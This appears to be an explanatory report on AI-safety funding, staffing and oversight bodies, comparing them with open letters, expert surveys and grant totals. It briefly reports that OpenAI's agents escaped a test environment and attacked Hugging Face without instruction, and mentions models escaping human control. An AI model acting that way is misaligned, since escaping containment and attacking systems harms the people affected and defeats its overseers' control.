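# Public warnings about AI risk and the money, staff and institutions devoted to AI safety

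## What counts as a warning, as safety funding and as capacity

AI safety is the work of preventing harm from artificial intelligence. It includes research on how to make AI systems behave as people intend, tests of what the systems can do, and oversight of the companies that build them. As this work grew into a field, researchers, company heads and governments publicly warned that advanced AI could cause catastrophic harm. Issuing a warning takes few resources, but research, testing and oversight require money, trained people and institutions, so it is reasonable to ask whether those resources match the warnings.

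People press the question because many of those who warn control large budgets. TechRadar's *The UK government wants to invest £100 million in a 'world first'* (2026) quotes Sam Altman, head of OpenAI, warning of new biological threats, and Demis Hassabis, head of Google DeepMind, saying that nuclear and biological risks may soon emerge. Hindustan Times' *After White House accord, Trump announces formation of Super Intelligence Force* (2026) reports that Dario Amodei of Anthropic has called for companies to pace the development of new models, with support from Altman and Elon Musk. OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic are frontier developers, the companies that train the most capable general-purpose AI models, and their heads have a large say in how much money, staff and computing power goes to safety.

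Someone who warns loudly about AI risk but spends little on safety may not believe the warning, may fear that a rival will overtake them, or may think that the task belongs largely to others. Altman has said that no company "can sufficiently mitigate these on their own". Budgets alone don't show which explanation applies or whether the warnings are right. President Donald Trump has repeatedly called the warnings a "hoax", Hindustan Times reported, and anyone who agrees with him would not see a small safety budget as a failing.

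### Which statements are warnings

A warning is a public statement by an expert, company, official body or group that advanced AI could cause severe or catastrophic harm. Anthropic's share prospectus qualifies because it lists "existential risk to humanity" among the risk factors, according to Tom's Hardware's *Trump tells federal agencies to use the term 'Super Intelligence'* (2026). But companies list risks in a prospectus partly to protect themselves against later lawsuits, so the phrase is weak evidence of what Anthropic's management expects.

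Official statements are often harder to classify. Henna Virkkunen, the European Commission's vice-president for technology, gave a warning when she said that the most advanced models "create risks on an entirely new scale". Help Net Security's *EU begins enforcing AI Act, putting AI models under the microscope* (2026) reports her remark beside a list of dangers that includes nuclear and biological incidents. Professional Security's *Budget comments* (2026) quotes the British Budget of October 2026 as stating that risks "increase as AI becomes more capable and widely deployed", which does not indicate how severe the harm might be. HM Treasury's *Chancellor unveils Britain's ambitious plan for AI* (2026) is more specific, mentioning cyber and biological threats, but it presents protection against them mainly as a condition for economic growth. Complaints about jobs or data centres' electricity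 use fall outside the definition, however strongly people feel them.

### Who pays, and for what

Money for safety comes from four kinds of source.

- Philanthropies make grants to non-profit research groups, training programmes and individual researchers.
- Frontier developers pay for their own safety teams and the computing power those teams use, and sometimes for outside research.
- Governments pay for testing institutes, regulators and public research grants.
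- Universities supply professors, doctoral students and laboratories.

The four overlap, so it is easy to count the same money twice. McAleese's *An Overview of the AI Safety Funding Situation* (updated January 2025), a tally of grants and other spending, describes a $20 million US National Science Foundation programme for 2023 and 2024. Open Philanthropy, a large private grant-maker, provided $5 million of this. That $5 million could appear in a philanthropic total, a government total and, once a laboratory has received it, a university total. McAleese also thinks philanthropies of this kind fund most of the academic safety groups he names.

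### Narrow and broad counts

Safety funding is money for research, evaluation or oversight that aims to prevent severe harm from AI systems. A narrow definition covers only work on catastrophic harm, such as mass casualties or a loss of human control over AI, while a broad one adds work on reliability, bias, privacy and everyday computer security. McAleese uses a narrow definition that covers research on risks from advanced AI, including existential risks, but leaves out fairness, privacy, disinformation and effects on the labour market.

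The choice of what to count can affect an estimate more than everything else in it. For universities, McAleese's lower bound is $220,000, which covers only academics connected with effective altruism, a philanthropic movement with a long-standing interest in AI risk. His upper bound, which includes other academics' contributions, is $64 million, nearly 300 times as much. His best guess is about $1 million a year before the National Science Foundation's programme. Much academic work on making AI systems robust or transparent might help to prevent a catastrophe, and there is no agreed rule for how much of it to count.

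Government totals also depend on what is counted. *Budget Bytes* (2026), from the UK technology trade association techUK, breaks down the October 2026 Budget. The UK AI Security Institute, which tests advanced models, was to get another £120 million. A new programme against AI-assisted biological threats was to get £165 million, and with two cyber-defence projects the total for "AI security" came to more than £415 million. The whole AI package passed £700 million, but it also included a chip design academy and money to back British AI companies. A writer could therefore accurately quote a total almost six times the institute's share. It is also unclear exactly what the £415 million covers. Professional Security lists £40 million for a unit to investigate incidents with rogue AI agents, which belongs in even the narrowest count of safety funding but is not among techUK's highlights.

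Headcounts have the same weakness. *AI Safety Field Growth Analysis 2025* (2025) credits the Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence, a British research centre, with the equivalent of 25 full-time staff. A member of the centre replied that perhaps a quarter of its work bore on the governance of the most transformative AI. Another commenter objected that the count leaves out many researchers who work on safety at organisations that do not use the word.

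Even a public body whose main job is AI oversight spends some of its money on work outside safety in the narrow sense. The EU's AI Act requires developers of the most advanced models to guard against large-scale dangers. Help Net Security's list includes nuclear, chemical and biological incidents, cyberattacks, models that escape human control, manipulation of people and breaches of their fundamental rights. The Act also covers copyright. Mondaq's *The European Commission's First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* (2026) explains that when the Commission first used its powers to demand information, on 29 August 2026, it sent one set of requests about safety and security and another to more than 30 companies that had not published summaries of their training data. Some observers support this broader focus. Laura Lazaro Cabrera of the Center for Democracy & Technology, an advocacy group,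 told the Swedish outlet behind Dagens PS's *EU blir världens AI-polis* (2026) that the Commission should not put all its supervisory resources into cybersecurity and loss of control.

### Pledges, plans, appropriations and outlays

Sums in the news differ in how close they are to being spent. A pledge is a promise to give. A plan is an amount a government or company says it intends to spend. An appropriation is a law that supplies public money, and an outlay is the payment itself.

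In the United States, according to a Congressional Budget Office (CBO) guide, an authorisation act establishes or continues a programme and may name a sum that Congress is allowed to provide later. For most such programmes, the money comes only with an appropriation act. The agency then takes on an obligation, which is a binding commitment such as a signed contract, and makes an outlay when it pays. Appropriated money lapses if the agency does not commit it in time, and Congress can also cancel it. An appropriation is therefore stronger evidence of spending than an authorisation, but it is not proof.

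Funding figures for a single body can differ widely, as they do for CAISI, the US government's AI testing centre. A House bill would give it $20 million a year. The bill's sponsor, Representative Jay Obernolte, thinks it needs closer to $100 million, and he offered an amendment for that amount but withdrew it. According to FedScoop's *CAISI would benefit from more resources, OSTP director tells lawmakers* (2026), the centre received $10 million in fiscal 2026, the only one of the three amounts it could spend that year.

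Pledges need still more care. OpenAI and Anthropic promised the British biosecurity programme credits for the use of their models, worth "up to" £200 million according to techUK. That figure is a maximum, the credits' value depends on what the companies charge for their own models, and credits cannot pay biologists' salaries. Private grants can also go unpaid. The FTX Future Fund, the charitable arm of a cryptocurrency exchange, had awarded an estimated $32 million to AI safety by August 2022 and collapsed with the exchange that November. McAleese cautions that some of those grants may never have reached their recipients. Even a reliable grant can distort annual totals. In 2021, Open Philanthropy gave a Berkeley research centre $11 million to cover five years, which looks like a surge in funding that year and a drop afterwards unless the analyst spreads it over the full period.

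### The overseers and what they can do

Four kinds of overseer recur in the debate.

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), called the AI Safety Institute until February 2025, tests the most powerful models before their release, according to The Straits Times' *Britain pledges more funding to guard against AI risks* (2026). The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) evaluates models for the US Commerce Department under voluntary agreements with developers. The EU AI Office, part of the European Commission, enforces the AI Act's rules for general-purpose models. Third-party evaluators, such as the non-profit METR and Apollo Research, are outside organisations that test developers' models or investigate their incidents.

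CAISI began in 2023 as the US AI Safety Institute and got its new name in June 2025, when the Trump administration dropped "safety" from the title (MeriTalk, *Obernolte Plans to Introduce Bill to Permanently Establish CAISI*, 2026). In autumn 2026, after Trump had told federal agencies to write "Super Intelligence" in place of "artificial intelligence", it became the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI). It did most of its work under the name CAISI. NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)* lists tasks ranging from testing for cyber, biological and chemical dangers to guarding against "burdensome" foreign regulation of American technology, so the center's budget is not purely a safety budget.

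Institutional capacity is what such a body can do with its money, staff, computing power, access to models, legal authority and stable leadership. A shortage of any one can cancel the benefit of the others. CAISI has some of the strongest technical talent in Washington, according to Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need* (2026), but no federal agency or company has a legal duty to listen to it, and the White House removed a newly chosen head after four days. AISI has no direct regulatory powers either, but Transformer credits it with more influence because it has almost six times CAISI's funding and close links with the rest of government. The AI Office, unlike the other two, has the legal authority to demand documents, run its own evaluations and impose fines. But its unit for the most advanced models had trouble hiring and had no permanent head from mid-2024 to the end of 2025,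 according to tportal's *Bruxelles povlači kočnicu najmoćnijim tvrtkama* (2026), which draws on Politico's coverage.

More money does not immediately increase capacity. Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, told Congress that people who can test advanced models could easily earn more in the private sector, FedScoop reported. Economists use the term "absorptive capacity" for the amount of extra money an organisation or field can spend well. McAleese suspects that AI safety is mainly short of experienced leaders. One training programme in 2023 had 460 applicants and took about 60, though it cost less than $1 million to run. He infers that a lack of people able to supervise limited the programme more than a lack of willing recruits or money.

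### Four meanings of "matched"

Whether resources match warnings depends on what "match" means, and four tests give different answers.

The growth test is whether resources rise as warnings do. The share test is whether safety keeps its share of all AI spending. Suppose, with invented numbers, that safety spending doubles from 50 to 100 while total AI spending rises from 10,000 to 40,000. Safety spending passes the growth test but fails the share test, because its share falls from 0.5% to 0.25%. It would have had to reach 200 to keep its share.

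Which result deserves more weight depends on whether the need for safety work grows as fast as the industry. If researchers can devise a method once and apply it to every model, the need grows more slowly, and a falling share of spending may do no harm. The falling share is a real loss if every new model and every new use requires its own tests. Total AI spending is also an imperfect measure of danger, because much of it goes on data centres that serve ordinary customers. The growth test is limited because warnings have no unit. Analysts can count signatures or speeches but cannot measure how much alarm has grown, so the test can show little more than whether warnings and resources are moving in the same direction.

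Adequacy measures whether bodies can do the tasks that governments or companies have given them. In the invented example, 100 is more than enough if those tasks cost 80 and far too little if they cost 500, but growth and share would be the same in both cases. *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (Stan, 2026) reported that the AI Office's unit for the most advanced models had 36 people when it was about to gain its powers. Dagens PS put the unit at about 35 of the office's 145 staff and said it probably needed more than 150. If that is right, the unit had less than a quarter of the people it needed. But Dagens PS doesn't explain how it arrived at 150, and most estimates of need also lack an explanation. They often come from people with a stake in the answer, such as the sponsor of a bill.

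Timing, the last of the four, is how long after a warning the money arrives. It depends on which warning you count from and whether you count to the announcement or the spending. In July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that its models had escaped a test environment and hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. The British government announced its extra £120 million for AISI on 24 October, about three months later. The wait for the spending was longer, because the announcement was only a plan. Counted from the warnings that led Britain to found the institute in 2023, the delay was years, although the institute had received other money in between.

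## Public statements and surveys: who has warned, and what they asked for

Warnings about AI became more frequent and urgent between 2015 and 2026, but few of the people who issued them asked for money. More often they asked for a pause, a law or just attention. This makes it hard to compare warnings with resources, since a statement that doesn't specify funding, staff or institutions sets no target for them.

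### Open letters from 2015 to 2025

In January 2015 the Future of Life Institute (FLI), a non-profit that campaigns on risks from powerful technologies, published an open letter about priorities for AI research. Stephen Hawking, Elon Musk and many leading AI researchers signed it. They wrote warmly about AI's benefits and asked for more research on making systems "robust and beneficial", without naming a sum. Two years later a group of researchers and laboratory heads agreed on the Asilomar Principles, which take their name from the Californian conference centre where they met. One principle was that investment in AI should come with funding for research on its beneficial use. Even Yann LeCun, who doubts that AI threatens humanity's existence, supported the principles, according to the overview *What open letters have been written about AI safety?*

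FLI asked for much more in a March 2023 letter, which called on all laboratories to stop, for at least six months, training systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's newest model. It also called for new regulators and public money for technical safety research, but the pause got most of the attention. The computer scientists Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell supported the letter, and Musk was the only head of an AI company to do so.

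Two months later the Center for AI Safety, a non-profit in San Francisco, published its one-sentence *Statement on AI Extinction Risk*, declaring that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be "a global priority" alongside other dangers such as pandemics and nuclear war. This time company leaders signed, including Sam Altman of OpenAI, Daniela Amodei of Anthropic and Lila Ibrahim of Google DeepMind, according to NDTV's *Will AI End Humanity?* The statement did not commit them to any action, and company heads were evidently more willing to endorse a grave warning than a restriction on their own work.

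Later in 2023, Bengio, Geoffrey Hinton and other researchers wrote that companies and public funders should put at least a third of their AI research budgets into safety and ethical use. In October 2025, FLI again called for restrictions, this time a ban on developing superintelligence, meaning AI that outperforms people at almost all mental tasks. The ban would last until there was "strong public buy-in" and a broad scientific consensus that developers could build it safely. Reaching that consensus would presumably take a great deal of research, but the statement doesn't mention who would pay for it.

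### Warnings from inside the companies in 2026

On 28 July 2026, more than 1,200 employees of frontier AI developers published a short statement called "Pacing the Frontier". They asked the US government to support an international effort to build the tools needed to "deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development" (MLex, *Frontier US AI employees call for 'pacing' of development*, 2026). The signatories worked at Anthropic, Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Meta and included senior executives (Nolan, *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*, 2026). OpenAI and Anthropic then endorsed the statement as companies, according to the blogger thezvi in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*.

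The signatories argued that the leading companies might soon automate AI research, so that AI's abilities could grow faster than anyone's understanding of the systems. Every company and country is also under pressure not to slow down alone. The Decoder's *Frontier AI developers urge international coordination to pace automated research* notes that the signatories asked for the ability to slow development but did not ask anyone to slow down yet.

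More than 200 people, including economists and Nobel laureates, signed a letter earlier that month titled "We Must Act Now". They urged governments and businesses to prepare for an economic transformation larger and faster than the Industrial Revolution, according to CMS's *'We Must Act Now'* (2026). The letter was about economic upheaval, so only part of it could count as a warning of catastrophe.

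In September, individuals began to warn in starker terms. Jacob Coxon, who had worked on training models at OpenAI and Anthropic, resigned on 8 September and wrote that neither company was acting responsibly (SmarterArticles, *Most Americans Fear AI Extinction*, 2026). He said that AI's builders "earnestly believe that it could kill us all by the end of the decade". Paul Christiano, a well-known researcher on how to keep AI systems under control, then warned of a "meaningful risk" of losing control irreversibly "in the very near term" (Chivers, *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher's human extinction warning*, 2026).

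Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, published the fullest proposal that month, *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026). He gave two reasons for changing his mind about slowing down: AI had started to speed up the building of its own successors, and OpenAI's agents had attacked Hugging Face without anyone telling them to. He feared that within 6 to 12 months a similar but more capable swarm of agents could take over much of the internet and do hundreds of billions of dollars of damage. He argued that a pause in 2023 would have made little sense because researchers could not have learned much about the dangers of later models from the weak ones they had then, but that they could now learn a great deal from an extra year or two.

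His plan had three steps. Each developer would admit outside evaluators and give them employee-like access; companies in democratic countries would agree on safety standards and limits to the pace of progress; and governments would seek an agreement that included authoritarian states. Amodei committed Anthropic to admitting the evaluators without waiting for its rivals. Altman promised that OpenAI would do the same, according to Outlook India's *Why AI's Frontier Leaders Are Warning About The Race They Started*. On 28 September, Hinton and Bengio published another paper with Jakub Pachocki of OpenAI, Jack Clark of Anthropic and others.

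By November Amodei wanted legislation, and *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) listed five elements for a law: risk assessments, testing and auditing, embedded evaluators, speed limits that prevent AI from improving itself without restraint, and a slower pace at the frontier. He still thought stopping development was neither feasible nor desirable.

| Date | Statement | Who wrote or signed it | Request for money or staff | Request for a pause, ban or law |
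|---|---|---|---|---|
| January 2015 | FLI letter on research priorities | AI researchers, Hawking, Musk | More research, no sum | None |
| 2017 | Asilomar Principles | Researchers and laboratory heads | Research funding alongside investment, no sum | None |
| March 2023 | FLI pause letter | Bengio, Russell, Musk and others | Public money for safety research, no sum | Six-month pause and new regulators |
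| May 2023 | One-sentence statement | Researchers and company heads | None | None |
| Late 2023 | Paper on managing AI risks | Bengio, Hinton and others | At least a third of AI research budgets | Government oversight |
| October 2025 | FLI superintelligence statement | Researchers and public figures | None | Ban until two conditions hold |
| July 2026 | "Pacing the Frontier" | Over 1,200 company employees | Government support for building tools, no sum | None yet, only the means to slow down |
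| September 2026 | "We Must Pace the Frontier" | Amodei | Outside evaluators inside each developer | Agreed limits on the pace of progress |
| November 2026 | "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2" | Amodei | Embedded evaluators | A law with five elements |

Only the late-2023 paper gave a figure for its request. The 2026 requests would still cost money, because someone has to employ the evaluators and develop the tools for slowing down. They would also take skilled people from organisations such as METR. Most of what the signatories wanted was a change in how fast companies develop AI, and a government could spend generously on research without acting on that.

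### What AI researchers think

An open letter records only the people who agreed with it. Surveys also reach some who would never have signed.

The longest series of surveys comes from AI Impacts, a research project that Katja Grace leads. It questions researchers who have published at leading AI conferences or in leading AI journals. AI Impacts' *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers* lists four rounds, with 352 respondents in 2016, 738 in 2022, 2,778 in 2023 and 1,580 in 2024.

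*Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024) reports that in the 2023 round, 70% of 1,329 respondents wanted society to prioritise AI safety research more than it did at the time. The options ranged from "much less" to "much more". The question defined safety research as work that aims mainly to reduce AI's risks rather than improve its abilities, and its examples ranged from long-term existential risk to methods for finding bias in models. The 70% could therefore include researchers who cared only about bias.

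AI Impacts ran its next survey in December 2024 but did not publish the results until September 2026. It wrote to 19,874 researchers, received 2,052 replies, and kept 1,580 after removing people invited by mistake. Of these respondents, 72% wanted more or much more safety research, according to the Hungarian business site Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026). The answers predate the Hugging Face attack and the letters of 2026, so they may understate how worried researchers had become by September 2026.

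Older surveys suggest that most of the shift happened early. In 2016, 47% of respondents wanted safety to have more priority. *Ethics and Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2021) reports that a separate team later asked how much AI safety "should be prioritized relative to today" and found 68% in favour of more. That team defined safety as making systems more robust, more trustworthy and better at following their operators' intentions, and cautioned that the change in definition might explain some of the increase. The share has since risen only slightly, to 70% and then 72%.

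The survey question always compares safety work with its current level, which rose between 2016 and 2024 as the field grew. A steady 70% could therefore mean that most researchers kept wanting more however much they got. But respondents did not have to take the money from anything else, and people readily say yes to more research on those terms. The surveys are decent evidence that researchers think safety gets too little attention, but they tell us almost nothing about how much researchers would spend on it.

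Answers to the question about catastrophe changed more. In 2023 the median respondent gave a 5% chance that AI would cause human extinction or a similarly permanent and severe loss of human power. In the 2024 round the median was 10% and the average was 18.3%. When AI Impacts combined three versions of the question, 51% of respondents gave a chance of at least 10%, and 26% gave at least 25%.

These figures have drawn heavy criticism. In January 2024, many headlines said researchers saw a 5% chance of AI wiping out humanity. Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* addressed this claim. The headlines omitted that the figure also covered humanity losing power, and they made the median of widely scattered guesses sound like an agreed estimate. Publishing machine learning papers also doesn't make someone an expert in predicting humanity's future.

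The low response rate, 15% in 2023 and 10% in 2024, is a more serious problem for the surveys. In the comments under Grace's (2024) *Survey of 2,778 AI authors*, a reader argued that researchers who don't worry about AI may not have opened the invitation. The survey team had checked for response bias and found that most groups of researchers responded at similar rates. That is reassuring about the characteristics the team could observe, but these didn't include how worried the non-respondents were. The 2024 sample probably also has too few people from frontier developers, who publish less than they used to. It is unclear how this affects the results, because those companies employ both people keen to build AI and many of the people who signed in July 2026.

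In late 2025, researchers at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) asked 272 experts from 37 countries to rate 24 kinds of AI risk anonymously, read one another's reasoning and revise their answers over three rounds. The experts judged 18 of the 24 more than 10% likely to cause a catastrophe by 2030, according to IDM's *AI Risks Could Turn Catastrophic by 2030, Experts Warn*. A catastrophe meant more than a million deaths, losses above $100 billion, or civilisation-scale damage to democracy or privacy. The financial threshold is far easier to reach than a million deaths, and the 24 risks included inequality and environmental harm.

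The MIT panel also estimated each risk with cost-effective precautions in place. The experts lowered their estimates for all 24 risks, and only five stayed above 10%, though all remained above 5%. This is more relevant to safety budgets than a forecast of disaster alone, since it implies that the experts expected spending to reduce the danger.

Newer surveys are small. The news site Cybernews questioned 103 researchers between 1 and 9 October 2026, according to Playtech's *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI*. Nearly 40% favoured slowing the most advanced AI, and about 64% found it at least somewhat plausible that self-improving AI would pose a major risk to humanity within five years. Yet 48.5% expected AI's long-term effect on humanity to be good. With 103 respondents, random error alone is roughly ten percentage points either way. *AI researchers sound alarm over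 self-improving systems and catastrophic risk* (Sandle, 2026) described a survey, possibly the same one, in which more than half wanted to slow or stop frontier development.

### What the public thinks

In October 2025 YouGov polled 1,770 American adults for Yahoo News on how likely AI was to destroy humanity. SmarterArticles reports that 53% answered somewhat or very likely, and 63% said the same of AI becoming too advanced for humans to control. In the same poll, 85% of people who had used chatbots found them at least somewhat helpful. Many respondents must therefore expect disaster from a technology they are content to use. Either they hold the belief loosely, or they see no point in giving up chatbots on their own.

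Most people polled also support AI oversight. NDTV cites a survey in which 83% favoured regulating AI or slowing it down, and 65% thought US companies should pace development even if China did not agree to do so. The survey was by the AI Policy Institute, an American group that campaigns for AI regulation. The 83% figure combines two policies, and someone might want strict product rules without a slowdown. The polling figures do not measure how much tax, or how much delay in getting new products, people would accept in return for oversight.

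### Are the companies' warnings promotion?

Many people suspect that AI companies warn about their products in order to sell them. A developer that says its technology may be powerful enough to endanger humanity is also telling investors that the technology is very powerful. The timing of Amodei's essay fed this suspicion, because Anthropic had already submitted a confidential draft prospectus for a share offering. In *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*, the newsletter writer Alberto describes the view that the essay was "a marketing ploy ahead of the IPO", although he takes Amodei at his word. Quartz had similarly written in January that an earlier essay read partly as a "positioning statement".

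Regulation could help the companies too. A firm with tens of billions in revenue can absorb the expense of audits and risk assessments more easily than a new competitor can. An agreed slowdown would also tend to keep OpenAI and Anthropic in front. Amodei gave this argument some support when he wrote that a coordinated strategy would give developers time for safety work "without sacrificing commercial advantage". The Chinese newspaper Global Times accused him of trying to hold back China's AI through "regulatory monopolies", Alberto reported. A reputation for caution also helps with hiring. Amodei has said that many recruits chose Anthropic because of its responsible practices.

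There is good evidence that promotion does not fully explain the warnings. Hawking and others signed FLI's first letter more than seven years before OpenAI released ChatGPT, and Amodei was working on AI's risks by 2016, long before he founded Anthropic. The supposed bid for favourable rules also went badly in September 2026, when Trump rejected a slowdown outright and China dismissed the idea as a "Cold War playbook". However, a company's proposal can fail and still be self-interested.

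Warnings are harder to explain as marketing when the speaker gives something up to make them. Coxon gave up a job at one of the world's most valuable start-ups and told the public that his former employers were behaving irresponsibly. Daniel Kokotajlo left OpenAI in 2024 and refused to sign an agreement not to criticise it, although he expected to lose his shares in the company as a result. OpenAI later said it would not take them away. These cases are good evidence that the two men were sincere, but little evidence about the companies, since both left because they disagreed with how their employers behaved.

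Companies can also point to sacrifices, but these are harder to judge. Altman said the Hugging Face attack forced OpenAI to pause training, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026). A pause is expensive, but a company that has just lost control of its own agents has ordinary reasons to stop, including its legal exposure. Amodei says Anthropic has many times given up revenue or much of its commercial lead for its mission. thezvi accepts this only in part in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, arguing that Anthropic sometimes makes sacrifices to do the right thing, sometimes doesn't, and sometimes has no choice.

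Some of the people warning about AI have no AI products to sell. Hinton told the BBC that a 10% chance of AI killing everyone, potentially within a decade, did not seem unreasonable to him. Most of the researchers who answered the AI Impacts survey work on AI's abilities, so giving safety more priority could reduce funding for their own projects. Pope Leo XIV has devoted an encyclical to AI. The sponsors of three state AI safety laws called the recent hacking by AI agents "a warning shot to us all" in *A Joint Statement of State Legislative Sponsors of Frontier AI Safety Laws* (New York State Assembly, 2026).

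Some people outside the companies have interests of their own, however. Legislators want to defend their laws, and safety non-profits raise donations partly by describing the danger. These incentives differ from the companies' and sometimes conflict with them. Because so many people with different interests give similar warnings, a sales campaign by two or three firms is unlikely to be the source of them all, though promotion could still explain how company heads word and time their own.

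### What signatures leave out

We can learn little from counting names, as "Pacing the Frontier" illustrates. A copy of the list from 28 July, which akrolsmir (2026) saved in *Pacing the Frontier*, contains 1,134 signatories, of whom 267 were anonymous and only 70 left a public comment. Anonymous signatories gain no publicity, which counts against the promotion theory, but they also risk very little. The Decoder noted that the signatories disagree with one another. The total does not distinguish people who think AI will probably kill everyone from people who only want an emergency brake.

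Signing also doesn't commit anyone to act on the text, and Musk's signature on the pause letter in March 2023 was a poor guide to what he would do with his money. He founded his own AI company, xAI, that same year, and it has since raised $20 billion in a single funding round. He may have concluded that he should compete if others would not stop.

A letter also leaves out everyone who declined to sign, and many experts dissent. AI Impacts' 2024 round asked researchers what pace of AI progress over the next five years would make them most optimistic: 34% chose faster, 34% slower and 29% the current pace. More respondents worried seriously about AI spreading false information (83%) than about powerful AI with badly set goals (46%). Portfolio cites a study of more than 4,000 AI researchers in which only 3% named existential risk, unprompted, as their main concern. A person can rank a danger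 low among their worries and still think it deserves more research, so the 3% is compatible with the 72% who favored more research.

Forecasters also disagree about the size of the danger. IDM cites a past forecasting tournament, run by the Forecasting Research Institute, that arrived at a risk of roughly 3% that AI will wipe out humanity this century. In a 2025 Pew Research Center survey, 56% of AI experts expected AI to have a positive effect on the United States over the next 20 years, compared with 17% of American adults.

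## What grant records show about philanthropic funding

Private donors were funding AI safety research years before most governments took an interest. Many of them publish their grants, so philanthropy is the easiest part of safety funding for outsiders to check. Manifund, an online platform for charitable grants, summarizes the field's funders in its *AI Safety Funder Bulletin* (2026). The entries add up to about $566 million for 2025 and about $1.85 billion for 2026. Published grants support most of the 2025 total, but the 2026 total is mostly forecasts and targets, with a few guesses.

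### How analysts build a total

To produce a yearly total, an analyst adds up the grants that count as AI safety in the largest funders' grant lists, then adds an estimate for donors who publish nothing. McAleese used roughly this method in *An Overview of the AI Safety Funding Situation*.

AI safety grants are difficult to identify because each funder files them under its own headings. Open Philanthropy, which renamed itself Coefficient Giving in November 2025, gave about $2.3 million to an organisation called ERA for fellowships on reducing risks from advanced AI. The copy of the grant record in Longterm Wiki's *ERA* lists the grant under "Global Catastrophic Risks Capacity Building", so an analyst who counted only grants under the AI heading would miss it.

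Public lists are also incomplete. In 2026 Coefficient Giving made its largest ever AI safety grant, $160 million to Resolution, a new research organisation led by Geoffrey Irving. Manifund found that the grant was still missing from the public database on 1 November. An omission that large matters a great deal, because Open Philanthropy's average AI safety grant had been $1.67 million. Smaller funders' records have gaps too. The public database of the Long-Term Future Fund, which gave small grants to individuals and new projects, lists 700 grants worth $30.6 million, while the fund's own payout chart shows 823 worth $35.5 million. Old entries can also change. The 2025 total for one Coefficient fund fell from $97 million to $85 million within two weeks, apparently because staff had re-dated or reclassified some grants.

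Regranting, in which funders pass on money from other funders, leads to double counting. About half of the Long-Term Future Fund's income came from Open Philanthropy, so McAleese subtracted those payments before adding the two funders together. Manifund doesn't remove such overlaps and argues that they hardly affect the overall picture. That seems right for 2026. For example, the AI Safety Tactical Opportunities Fund had given $2.8 million through Manifund's platform by November, which is tiny compared with $1.85 billion.

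Multi-year grants distort the totals more, and they have grown since Open Philanthropy's five-year, $11 million award of 2021. Coefficient Giving's *We're Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity* (2026) describes more than $70 million over two years for Redwood Research, a technical safety group, and $68 million over three years for Epoch AI, which tracks AI progress. An analyst who counts both grants in full in 2026 would add $138 million to that year's total, although the two organisations would have only about $58 million of it to spend per year.

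### From 2014 to 2024

The earliest series, *Changes in funding in the AI safety field* (2017), avoids the problem of multi-year grants by counting money when recipients spend it. It comes from the Centre for Effective Altruism, a charity that promotes the effective altruism movement, and covers organisations that were explicitly trying to reduce existential risk from superintelligent machines. They spent an estimated $1.75 million in 2014, almost all of it at the Future of Humanity Institute in Oxford and the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) in California. By 2016 more than 50 organisations had some programme on AI safety, and spending had reached $6.56 million. That total included company money, which the Centre estimated very roughly at $300,000 per researcher.

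Dating grants by award rather than by spending can change the trend, as Elon Musk's gift to FLI shows. He gave $10 million in 2015, the year he signed FLI's first open letter. This was about three times what the whole field spent that year. But grants take months to pass through university offices. The Centre assumed that FLI's grantees spent nothing in 2015, 37% of their money in 2016, 31% in 2017 and the rest later. On that schedule, a $10 million gift pays for $3.7 million of work in 2016 and $3.1 million in 2017. A series based on awards would show a spike in 2015 and then a fall, while the work was growing.

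Several large gifts in 2021 came from cryptocurrency. An anonymous donor gave MIRI $15.6 million, and FLI received a donation worth $665 million, more than Manifund's total for the entire field in 2025. McAleese left the FLI donation out of his chart. FLI has granted only a little of it in any one year, and its 2025 grants came to $7.08 million.

The FTX Future Fund's money also came from cryptocurrency. By the start of August 2022, the fund had awarded an estimated $32 million to AI safety, including $5 million for Elicit, a research tool, and $250,000 for AI Impacts' survey of AI researchers. McAleese excluded later grants from the estimate because many recipients had to return the money. The field also lost funding it had been counting on, since effective altruist organisations had expected hundreds of millions of dollars a year from the fund across all causes.

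Funding recovered fairly quickly. In 2023 Open Philanthropy gave about $46 million to AI safety, the Survival and Flourishing Fund (SFF) about $30 million and the Long-Term Future Fund about $4.3 million, for a total of about $80 million. For 2024 McAleese counted $111.2 million from a longer list of sources, including $10 million from the US National Science Foundation and $9.9 million from OpenAI.

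Even the 2024 figure is uncertain. McAleese found $19.9 million in grants that year from SFF, one of the field's largest funders, and counted $13.2 million of that as AI safety. According to Manifund, SFF's own chart shows $41 million in giving for 2024, about twice McAleese's $19.9 million. The chart may include gifts from outside the rounds he examined.

| Year | Total | What it counts |
|---|---|---|
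| 2014 | $1.75 million | Spending by safety organisations (Centre for Effective Altruism) |
| 2015 | $3.28 million | Same |
| 2016 | $6.56 million | Same |
| 2017 | $10.5 million | Same, but a forecast |
| 2023 | About $80 million | Awards by three funds (McAleese) |
| 2024 | $111 million | Awards by a longer list of sources, including a government agency (McAleese) |
| 2025 | $566 million | Awards by private funders, wider definition (Manifund) |
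| 2026 | $1.85 billion | Expected awards by private funders, wider definition (Manifund) |

### The 2025 and 2026 totals, row by row

Manifund's 2025 total of $566.2 million is the sum of eight parts (409 + 60 + 35 + 30 + 15 + 10 + 6 + 1.2, in millions of dollars). The largest part, Coefficient Giving's $409 million, combines the public lists of two of its funds, with $324.3 million for Navigating Transformative AI and $85.0 million for a fund covering global catastrophic risks. The 2026 figures are much less well supported.

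| Funder | 2025 ($ million) | Expected 2026 ($ million) | Basis for the 2026 figure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coefficient Giving | 409 | 1,000 | The funder's own forecast of commitments |
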